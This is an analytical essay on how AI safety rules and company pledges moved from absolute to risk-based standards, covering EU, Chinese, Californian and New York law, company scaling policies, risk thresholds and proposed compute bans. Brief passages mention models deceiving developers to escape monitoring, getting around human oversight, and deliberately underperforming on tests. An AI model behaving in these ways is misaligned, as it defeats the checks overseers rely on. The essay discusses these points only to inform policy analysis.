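The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act set an absolute requirement for the data used to train and test high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The data had to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete." Unlike the first draft of SB 1047, the proposal gave companies no alternative if they couldn't meet the requirement.

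Researchers objected that nobody knew how to comply. Liza's *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act* collects several such complaints and adds a technical one. There is no theory for calculating exactly how much data a system needs, so nobody can say when a dataset is complete. If a system learns from unlabeled text or images, it isn't even clear what would count as an error.

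Suppose a company trains a diagnostic system on a million labeled X-rays, and 1,000 of the labels are wrong. It pays doctors to recheck every label, and they correct 99 percent of the mistakes. Ten errors remain, so the dataset would still be illegal under the 2021 wording.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for its intended purpose. The X-ray company could now use its data if it had done everything possible to correct it. The standard is still demanding, because "possible" doesn't obviously allow a company to stop when further checking gets expensive.

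The absolute wording still appears on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, where a summary above the current legal text says datasets must be "relevant, representative, and free of errors." The page warns that its summaries aren't legally binding, but a reader who stopped at the summary would think the EU demands perfect data.

The Commission's 2021 proposal allowed some risk of harm from AI. Like the final law, it required companies to reduce the dangers of a high-risk system until the residual risk was "acceptable," a word that neither text defines. The absolute wording applied to the data that went into a system.

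The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, did not change the wording about errors. Its main change to Article 10 was to move a provision on using sensitive personal data to detect bias into a new Article 4a.

The Omnibus's changes to the timetable mattered more. Companies had been due to comply with the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed this to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. The Commission had argued for a delay largely because the technical standards setting out how to comply weren't ready. Softening the data requirement had made it possible to meet in principle, but five years after the proposal companies still had no official instructions for meeting it.

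### China's guarantee of accuracy

China went through a similar change in three months. In April 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for generative AI. The draft required providers to be able to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, and it required everything their systems generated to be true and accurate. If a system produced content that broke the rules, the provider had three months to retrain it so that it wouldn't do so again.

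Chatbots regularly made things up at the time, so the requirement, read literally, would have kept all of them off the market. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that chatbots might never be able to meet it.

The final measures, issued in July 2023, require providers to take effective steps to improve the accuracy of their training data and of what their systems generate. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle no longer puts its provider in breach, as long as the provider has worked seriously on accuracy. The regulator also dropped the three-month deadline and exempted systems that companies develop but don't offer to the public in China.

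However, the final measures kept a flat ban on some political content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. No developer can guarantee that a chatbot will never produce a forbidden sentence or get a date wrong, but the regulator apparently cared more about forbidden content than factual errors. A government may keep a rule that nobody can obey perfectly if it wants the power to punish any lapse, so impossibility alone doesn't explain why absolute wording disappears.

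### Pledges to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could not put in place the safeguards its models' abilities required. The policy did not promise zero risk, because a model could still cause harm with every safeguard working as planned. But the commitment had no exception for cost or ordinary competition. The only exception Anthropic described was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

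Anthropic weakened the pledge in stages. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same capability level without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

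In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and removed its unilateral commitment to pause. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do. *Time* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead." The company also argued that if one careful developer paused, the least careful developers could take the lead and make the world less safe. It also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model was dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards, and it doubted that a single company could provide the strongest ones without government help.

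Critics replied that Anthropic had dropped the promise just as it was becoming important. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The organizers cited the February decision, and the signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including some who want AI development to speed up.

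Kaplan's argument is plausible for a pause that no other company joins, but every company in the race can make the same argument. Suppose three developers would each prefer to stop if the other two did, and each promises to pause only when it is clearly ahead. If they are roughly level, none of them has to stop, even if all three think the risk is unacceptable. A pledge with no exception for rivals could at least start a pause, though the company that made it might lose its customers and gain nothing.

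OpenAI made a similar change. Under its first framework, from December 2023, the company could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to make any adjustment public, to check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to stay more protective than the other developer.

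Whether such an exception makes sense depends on the danger. If a rival has already released a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, a second model with the same knowledge may add little risk, because a terrorist can use the first one. That reasoning doesn't work for accidents. If two systems each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2 percent:

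1 − 0.99² = 0.0199

A rival's carelessness therefore gives OpenAI a much better excuse for relaxing its protections against misuse than for relaxing those against loss of control.

### Whether impossibility or competition explains the changes

The best explanation for the changes in the EU and China is that each had proposed a requirement nobody could meet. Critics pointed to the one in the EU draft, and both governments then relaxed theirs while keeping most of the surrounding rules.

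Competition explains the company pledges better than unworkable standards do. A company whose only problem was an unworkable standard could have clarified its tests or chosen safeguards it could build. Anthropic and OpenAI instead made their commitments depend on what rivals did. The two explanations overlap, since Anthropic also complained about unclear tests. Companies also have a reason to emphasize competition, because saying that rivals would be more dangerous sounds better than saying that a pause would cost too much.

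SB 1047 doesn't fit either explanation neatly. The claim that it demanded the impossible probably helped change its wording, but Newsom vetoed the bill after Wiener had changed it. Rivalry between companies wasn't a strong objection, because the bill would have bound every large developer doing business in California. Rivalry between California and other places may have mattered more, if Newsom feared that strict rules would drive AI companies out of the state.

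Most of the changes were public. Legislators published each version of SB 1047, and Calvin wrote a guide to the August amendments. The Chinese regulator published both of its texts. Anthropic announced its 2026 revision and explained it to the press, although it had put its 2024 exception for reckless rivals in a footnote.

OpenAI's April 2025 announcement included the exception for rivals, but its list of changes left out a reduced commitment to test customized versions of its models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed the omission.

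SB 53 has since made it riskier for large developers to revise their frameworks quietly. The law took effect in January 2026, a month before Anthropic dropped its pledge. A large developer can still abandon a promise, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### How New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases

New York's RAISE Act contained a rule that was later dropped even though it never demanded absolute safety. As legislators passed it in 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as chemical weapons. A first violation could cost a developer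 up to $10 million, and later ones up to $30 million each.

Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a different law and opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to SB 53, City & State (2025) reported, and legislators strengthened it somewhat. She signed the original text on December 19, 2025, on the condition that legislators would amend it the following year. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that President Trump had signed an order a week earlier aimed at overriding state AI laws.

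On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed the replacement for the ban on releasing dangerous models, which had been law for 14 weeks. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the whole original text and requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, as California does. The maximum fines are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

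The idea of a duty of care remains only in the introductory findings, where legislators state that public safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care," but a court couldn't fine anyone for ignoring that statement.

The main requirement that New York dropped was the ban on release. The law firm Cooley's comparison of the two versions, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), also lists an independent audit among the dropped requirements, but the bill that legislators passed in 2025 did not require one.

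The new version of New York's law is stricter than California's in a few respects. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and they can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also add reporting requirements without new legislation.

The RAISE Act is strong evidence that absolute wording wasn't the main obstacle to strict AI laws in the United States. The original ban allowed any risk that a court would consider reasonable, and Hochul still removed it. In both states, a duty to disclose survived, but it lets each company set its own safety standard. A desire for matching rules, industry pressure and the threat of federal intervention probably all contributed, and none of them depends on whether a law promises zero risk.

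### Federal proposals and promises of permanent human control

Federal legislators have proposed stronger rules than either state's, but none had become law by early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues compared the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would not set binding federal safety standards. All three bills leave room for some risk.

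Political leaders have recently used more absolute language. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so no statute backs the promise yet.

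China made a similar statement after President Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen in November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." Trump mentioned only "joint guardrails," without giving details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement. China's 2023 measures are binding, but they regulate the data and content of public AI services and don't require human control of advanced systems.

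"Always" would be hard to turn into a legal rule. Suppose an AI agent makes ten million payments a day, and one employee can switch it off but reviews only a hundred of the payments. A regulator would have to decide whether that employee controls the agent, and whether control has ended if the switch fails for a minute. Treating every such failure as a violation would set a limit of zero on loss of control. Requiring the switch to work 99.99 percent of the time would be easier to check, but a prime minister would find that rule harder to announce because it would allow almost an hour without control each year.

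The closest enacted rules are much more modest. The EU AI Act will require companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but the Digital Omnibus postponed that duty along with the others. California requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk that a model will get around human oversight, and New York will do the same from January. Neither state makes it illegal to lose control of a model. A developer must report the loss if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives the developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

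## Setting a tolerable level of risk for frontier AI

American and British regulators of nuclear power and aviation state how much risk they will tolerate rather than demanding zero risk, and they can check their numbers against decades of records of what breaks and how often. Nobody has comparable records for frontier AI, so it is harder to set a tolerable level of risk, and a company can manipulate that level more easily.

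### How nuclear power and aviation state a limit

Under the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to either nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death or their existing risk of dying of cancer. The Commission put ordinary accidental deaths at about 5 per 10,000 people a year, so the first goal allows roughly one extra death a year per 2 million nearby residents. According to *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, the Commission compared nuclear plants with coal plants, their main competitors, while developing the goals.

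Nuclear meltdowns are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability from past accidents alone. Instead, they record how often pumps, valves and generators break, then use diagrams called fault trees to calculate how often enough of them would break together to cause a meltdown. The estimate will be too low if engineers miss a cause, as happened in Japan when calculations left out tsunamis.

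In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Regulators arrived at this number by working backward from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators then assumed that a plane has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a catastrophe, and divided the risk among them:

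1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The figure of 100 was a convenient guess, but the accident rate was measured, and later flights could show whether the guess was bad.

British law relies more on a general duty. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and regulators add numerical limits for some industries, including nuclear power. A company can refuse a safeguard only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a safeguard would save one life over a plant's lifetime, and officials value that at £2 million. At £3 million, the safeguard would fail a cost-benefit test, but the British duty would probably still require it. At £100 million, the duty probably would not. Critics call the duty vague and say it makes companies too cautious.

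British safety officials have also looked at the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which is probably why so many use one in a million a year for the risk to an individual. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. An AI regulator copying an existing limit for such an accident would have to choose among numbers that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

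Maritime regulators were more systematic. They calculated how much economic benefit aviation produces for each death it causes, and applied the same ratio to shipping. They measured benefit by company revenue. That would be a poor measure of AI's benefit, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company whose model helped make it.

### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

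AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Companies can test for that, but the risk also depends on how many people would try, whether they could get access to the model, and how well everyone else could defend themselves. A company that ignores these factors may restrict a model that few people would ever misuse.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds:

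1. A regulator or company sets a risk threshold, such as a maximum number of extra attacks a year.
2. Researchers build a risk model, which maps the steps between a capability and the harm it could cause.
3. They use it to estimate which capabilities would push the risk over the threshold, and which safeguards would bring it back down.
4. The company tests each new AI model for those capabilities and adds the safeguards when it finds them.

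One advantage is consistency. If a company measures cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can see whether it is treating one far more strictly than the other. Another is that the company commits to a limit before it sees any results. Once a model is finished and has a launch date, whatever risk it turns out to carry will tend to look acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues don't want risk thresholds to determine decisions automatically until risk estimates improve. Exceeding a threshold could instead require a company to run deeper tests or notify a regulator that can veto the release.

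### An example with 200 attempts a year

Suppose 200 groups a year try to build and use a biological weapon, and 0.1 percent of them would succeed without AI. A new model would raise the success rate to 0.3 percent. (All of these numbers are invented.) The model would then cause 0.4 extra attacks a year, or two every five years:

200 × (0.003 − 0.001) = 0.4

Now suppose a regulator tolerates 0.001 extra attacks a year, or one in a thousand years. The developer can release the model if its safeguards block 99.75 percent of the increase:

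1 − (0.001 ÷ 0.4) = 0.9975

The same limit gives a different requirement for each level of capability:

| Success rate with the model | Extra attacks a year without safeguards | Share of the increase that safeguards must block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1005% | 0.001 | None |
| 0.12% | 0.04 | 97.5% |
| 0.2% | 0.2 | 99.5% |
| 0.3% | 0.4 | 99.75% |
| 1% | 1.8 | 99.94% |

A zero-risk standard would put 100 percent in every row.

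The developer could gather evidence for 99.75 percent. By the rule of three, 1,200 realistic test attempts without a failure would support that figure with 95 percent confidence, but no number of tests could support 100 percent. Each attempt has to include everything a group does, not just a single request to the model. If the safeguards stopped 99.75 percent of requests, a group that made 100 independent requests would have about a 22 percent chance of getting at least one through.

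Reliability of 99.75 percent is not an extreme demand by engineering standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Khlaaf and Myers West, reproduces a four-level scale for the reliability of safety systems. A safeguard that fails 0.25 percent of the time would fall on the second-lowest level, and the highest level allows a failure rate of at most 0.01 percent. The comparison is imperfect, though, because attackers look for weaknesses in AI safeguards, while parts such as valves fail more or less at random.

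Measuring how much the model helps would be harder. To reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, researchers would need nearly 8,000 groups trying to make a weapon with the model and as many trying without it. Nobody could run that experiment, so testers have to study the separate steps of an attack, such as acquiring the material and releasing it.

Small improvements at each step can make an attack much more likely to succeed. If an attack has five steps and a group has a 25 percent chance of completing each, the attack succeeds about 0.1 percent of the time. Raising each chance to 31 percent roughly triples the overall success rate. A company that looked at one step at a time could easily dismiss a six-point improvement as minor.

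### What companies and regulators have adopted

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors.

Companies that sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must set measurable criteria for deciding whether a large-scale risk is acceptable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies must also leave a safety margin, because tests can understate what a model can do, models can improve after testing, and users can get around safeguards. The researchers found that companies often fail to include this margin. The Code sets these requirements but lets each company choose its own limit, and it accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate," as well as in numbers.

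The December 2025 assessment *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. The median overall score was 18 percent. On defining a risk tolerance, the highest score was Meta's 22 percent, followed by OpenAI's 16 percent.

Some companies described the harm they wanted to prevent fairly precisely. xAI named more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and OpenAI named the death or grave injury of thousands of people. But no company said how likely such an event would have to be before it held back a model, and none set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for users trying to get around them. In the example above, whether the developer may release its model depends on that target.

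The graders work for SaferAI, a non-profit, and took their criteria largely from a framework that one of them had helped to write. They also graded published promises, so a company may manage risk better or worse than its score suggests. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75 percent on governance but only 39 percent on analyzing and evaluating risk. Companies could therefore improve their governance quickly by imitating each other, but there may be little worth imitating yet on risk tolerance.

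### Estimating risk without failure data

The worked example depends on numbers that nobody knows. A developer might have some idea of how much its model helps an attacker, but intelligence agencies are better placed to know how many attackers there are. There have been too few serious incidents to check either estimate.

Suppose the number of attempts could be from 20 to 2,000 a year, and the model could raise the success rate by 0.02 to 2 percentage points. The model would then cause between 0.004 and 40 extra attacks a year. To meet the same limit of 0.001, the developer would need safeguards that block 75 percent of the increase in the best case and 99.9975 percent in the worst. A company that wanted to release its model could choose optimistic figures for both inputs without saying anything obviously false.

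A numerical limit can increase the temptation to underestimate risk, because everyone can see which estimate would let the company go ahead. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* suggests giving each step of an attack to a different assessor, so that no one person can steer the total toward a convenient answer. Regulators could also check the estimates, but that would take a lot of expertise and wouldn't supply the data the estimates lack.

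Defenders of risk thresholds reply that companies accept some level of risk anyway. This is a good reason to estimate the risk and publish the estimates. It is a weaker reason to approve a model because its estimated risk is slightly below the limit, when the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A regulator could require the pessimistic end of the range to meet the limit, but with a range this wide, that might keep out nearly every capable model and make the rule almost as strict in practice as a limit of zero.

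Ziosi and colleagues point out that discrimination and violations of rights are difficult to express as a probability multiplied by a severity. They also found no agreed way to combine different risks into one judgment about a model, or to decide whether a single unacceptable risk should be enough to stop its release.

### Vague words and moving baselines

Companies can also avoid the difficulty by using terms too vague to test. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that could substantially speed up AI research, and gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version mentioned only "substantially accelerating from historical rates." If a model doubled the pace of research, the company could now dispute whether doubling counts as substantial.

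The SaferAI graders found no clear justification for dropping the number, though there can be good reasons to drop one, for instance if it measures the wrong thing. In most places, an AI company can call a risk "acceptable" without having to convince anyone, whereas American workplace regulators, after the Supreme Court's benzene decision, had to show evidence that a risk was "significant" before they could act on it.

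Even a precise limit can fail to cap total risk if companies measure against a baseline that keeps rising. Many of them consider marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. Suppose the limit is 0.01 extra attacks a year, measured against the models already on the market. If companies release 40 models one after another and each adds 0.01, every model passes, but together they add 0.4 attacks a year. That is as much risk as the unprotected model in the earlier example, which the regulator wanted to stop.

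European transport regulators use a similar comparison, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Safety should improve over time under this rule, since each generation of trains must be at least as safe as the last. But each generation of AI is usually more capable, so the baseline risk can rise. Google DeepMind's newer framework lets the company justify a release by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models, and Anthropic and OpenAI added exceptions for cases where rivals act recklessly when they revised their pledges. If each company expects the others to be careless, they can all relax their standards without breaking their own rules.

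The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, replies that fixed limits could put careful companies at a disadvantage when their competitors use weaker safeguards. This is true, and no single company can solve the problem. A regulator could cap the total risk from all models and divide it among developers. The FAA did something like this for rocket launches when it replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards with a combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI regulator would have to decide how much of the allowance to reserve for companies that don't exist yet.

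### Limits chosen by the companies they bind

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts to rate statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are some of the averages:

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a limit | 1.44 |
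| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk is a problem | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform release decisions | 1.22 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted companies to use risk thresholds even though they doubted the estimates. The average response to a strict rule against releasing any model that exceeded the company's threshold was exactly zero, which could mean indifference or an even split. Private-sector respondents were less supportive than others of deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, with an average of about −0.1 compared with 0.7.

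The survey is two years old, fewer than half of the invited experts took part, and it had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea. Schuett, who led it, also co-wrote the proposal to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. But the survey's questions are unlikely to explain the experts' distrust of companies, because the experts rated other arrangements much higher.

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of replacing established safety thresholds with weaker ones, using an arms race with China and speculative existential risks as the excuse. They are mainly concerned with military systems and critical infrastructure. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions; they have no general test for vehicles. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a general test of a model's abilities likewise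 can't show that it is safe enough to help select targets.

They also object to new uses of old terms such as "safety case." Engineers traditionally write a safety case to show that a system meets a limit derived from what society will tolerate. Google DeepMind's framework instead described using the safety case to set a target for its safeguards. A company that does this has to meet a standard derived from its own analysis.

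Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should calculate risks and let others decide which ones to accept. But he also recommended numbers, including an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, a risk similar to those of ordinary life.

The charge that companies have weakened safety thresholds is most convincing where a standard already existed. If a company puts a chatbot into a weapons system without meeting the usual military requirements, it has weakened a threshold. But nobody had set a limit on how much a general-purpose system may help a would-be poisoner, so companies had no threshold to weaken. Fear of extinction also doesn't lead naturally to loose limits, since a 1 percent chance of killing everyone would fail any standard that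 nuclear or aviation regulators have used. Since Khlaaf and Myers West wrote in April 2025, models have improved so much that it is harder to treat dangerous capabilities as speculation.

The two camps are closer on who should decide than their language suggests. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* calls regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and recommends that companies experiment with them in the meantime. The danger is that companies end up setting the thresholds permanently. Regulators can't simply take a threshold from public opinion, because answers in the Australian survey implied limits that differed by a factor of a thousand.

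### Whether "acceptable" should mean "reasonable"

While European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, the legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino compared two ways to define acceptable risk. The European Commission wanted companies to reduce the risks of high-risk systems "as far as possible" through design. The European Parliament wanted to consider what was reasonable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser 2023) explains why they preferred Parliament's version.

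A developer can always add one more safeguard, so "as far as possible" has no obvious stopping point. The Commission had already applied the phrase to medical devices and insisted that it left no room for economic considerations. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found uncertainty in industry about where to stop. Companies also seemed to keep weighing costs but hide it, much as the EPA apparently did when it set ozone limits. Under a reasonableness standard, a company can admit that it rejected a safeguard because of the cost, and a regulator can tell it that the reason isn't good enough.

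Companies that dislike a strict rule have an interest in calling it confusing, so their responses are weak evidence that the rule failed. "Reasonable" is also vague, as "acceptable" is, and a developer can call almost any decision reasonable until a court or regulator disagrees. Fraser replies that "as far as possible" wouldn't avoid this problem, because companies would satisfy it by following technical standards and the state of the art, which leaves value judgments to standards bodies and large technology companies. Fraser wants regulators and affected groups to guide what counts as reasonable.

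The final Act adopted neither side's wording. It requires companies to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible," and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Developers can therefore stop reducing a risk when further reduction isn't feasible, but the feasibility standard doesn't limit how much risk can remain. If the best available safeguards still leave a large risk, compliance depends on whether the company judges that risk "acceptable."

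### A shared limit on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase.

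Pachocki suggested measuring models by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that come next in a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model gives the correct words in a two-word text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4. This is roughly equivalent to choosing each word from four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

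But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. A limit on perplexity could push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. A company could use reinforcement learning to make a model far better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text.

Limits on computing power have a similar problem. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* recommends using computing power only to pick out models that need closer study, because it is a rough guide to capability, which is a rough guide to risk. A fixed perplexity limit would at least avoid the problem of moving baselines, since it wouldn't change when a rival released a new model. OpenAI's plan would still need someone to decide which safeguards are adequate at each step, and the companies it would cover all profit from moving to the next step.

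### When a tolerance becomes symbolic

A risk tolerance that nobody measures can be as symbolic as a zero-risk rule, and it is worse in that breaches are harder to prove. Campaigners could use the Delaney clause against Red No. 3 because the rule was so clear that the FDA was plainly in breach of it. If a company promises to keep risk "acceptable", its critics have no such clear standard to hold it to. Even a disaster wouldn't prove that the company broke its promise, because it could say that the risk had been acceptable and the outcome unlucky.

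A safety framework can change what a company does even if it sets no numerical limit on risk. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a capability threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not said what probability of an attack it would tolerate. The capability threshold was still specific enough to make the company act, but nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the new safeguards reduced the risk enough.

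Outsiders could test a framework by asking the company to name, in advance, a result that would stop its next release. A developer in the worked example could say it would hold the model back if more than 0.25 percent of test attempts got past its safeguards. If a company can't name one, its risk tolerance probably isn't constraining it.

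## The case for absolute prohibitions on dangerous AI

Many supporters of a ban on superintelligence would object to setting an acceptable level of risk even if companies measured the risk honestly. Such a level lets developers repeatedly take a small chance of disaster, and these supporters think nobody should take such chances with human extinction. The main proposals are less strict than this argument suggests. They ban certain acts or require strong evidence of safety, but none explicitly requires zero risk.

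### Irreversible harm and compounding risk

Safety rules usually improve after accidents, but nobody would be left to improve them after an extinction. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that people drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Many people died because of the delay, but car crashes never threatened to end civilization.

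Small risks also compound. If the chance of extinction is r every year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)^n. Over 50 years:

- at 1 percent a year, 0.99^50 ≈ 61 percent
- at 0.1 percent a year, 0.999^50 ≈ 95 percent

If the yearly risk of AI causing human extinction never falls, the chance of survival eventually approaches zero, however small the risk is. But humanity can have a good chance of surviving indefinitely without eliminating it, as long as the risk keeps falling fast enough. Suppose the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by 10 percent of its value each year. The yearly risks then add up to 10 percent (0.01 ÷ 0.1) over all time, which leaves about a 90 percent chance that AI never causes extinction. If the risk falls by only 2 percent of its value each year, the sum is 50 percent and the long-run chance of survival is about 61 percent, roughly the same as over 50 years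 at a constant 1 percent.

Compounding is therefore a good argument for a limit that tightens quickly or starts very low. A constant annual risk of one in a million adds up to about one in 20,000 over 50 years.

The argument also matters less if most of the danger comes from a single event, the first creation of superintelligence. In that case compounding applies mainly to the other dangers people face while they wait, such as war and engineered pandemics, and it becomes a reason not to wait too long.

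Supporters of a ban also make a simpler argument, which doesn't depend on compounding, that the risk is too high. In a 2023 survey, 38 percent of researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI better than humans at every task would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a position that doesn't require demanding zero risk.

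### Whether a ban is easier to check

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that would ban any AI training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission.

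Supporters of a cap on training compute would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. An inspector can count the operations used in training without estimating any risk. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a similar limit in 1974, when they capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Running at half that speed, they would take four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 operations. But they would reach 10^22, the threshold for requiring approval, in about two weeks, so a developer could carry out some runs without the required approval and without inspectors noticing.

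A treaty is also harder to weaken than a company pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI each loosened their own commitments, but permanently raising the treaty's limit would require both the United States and China to agree.

Even an unchanged limit could lose its effect as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run within the limit could produce a model that would take 243 times as much computing to train today, or about 2.4 × 10^26 operations. That is more than twice the computing threshold in California's SB 1047.

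One response is to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes an international agency that could do this. The draft treaty also allows it, and bans research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train.

That research ban is much harder to define than a cap on computing, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may work just as well for a general one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a later MIRI paper on how to enforce such a ban, takes no position on where restricted research begins. The claim that bans are easy to check is therefore fairly convincing for large training runs but weak for research.

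### False confidence in safety frameworks

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that AI companies' safety frameworks make the companies look better informed than they are. Their review, written in their own names rather than on behalf of MIRI, covers five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since revised theirs.

None of the five stated how much residual risk the company would accept, or described a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Several treated test results as facts about a model, although a test can show that a model has an ability but can't show that it lacks one. A capable model might also do badly on a test on purpose.

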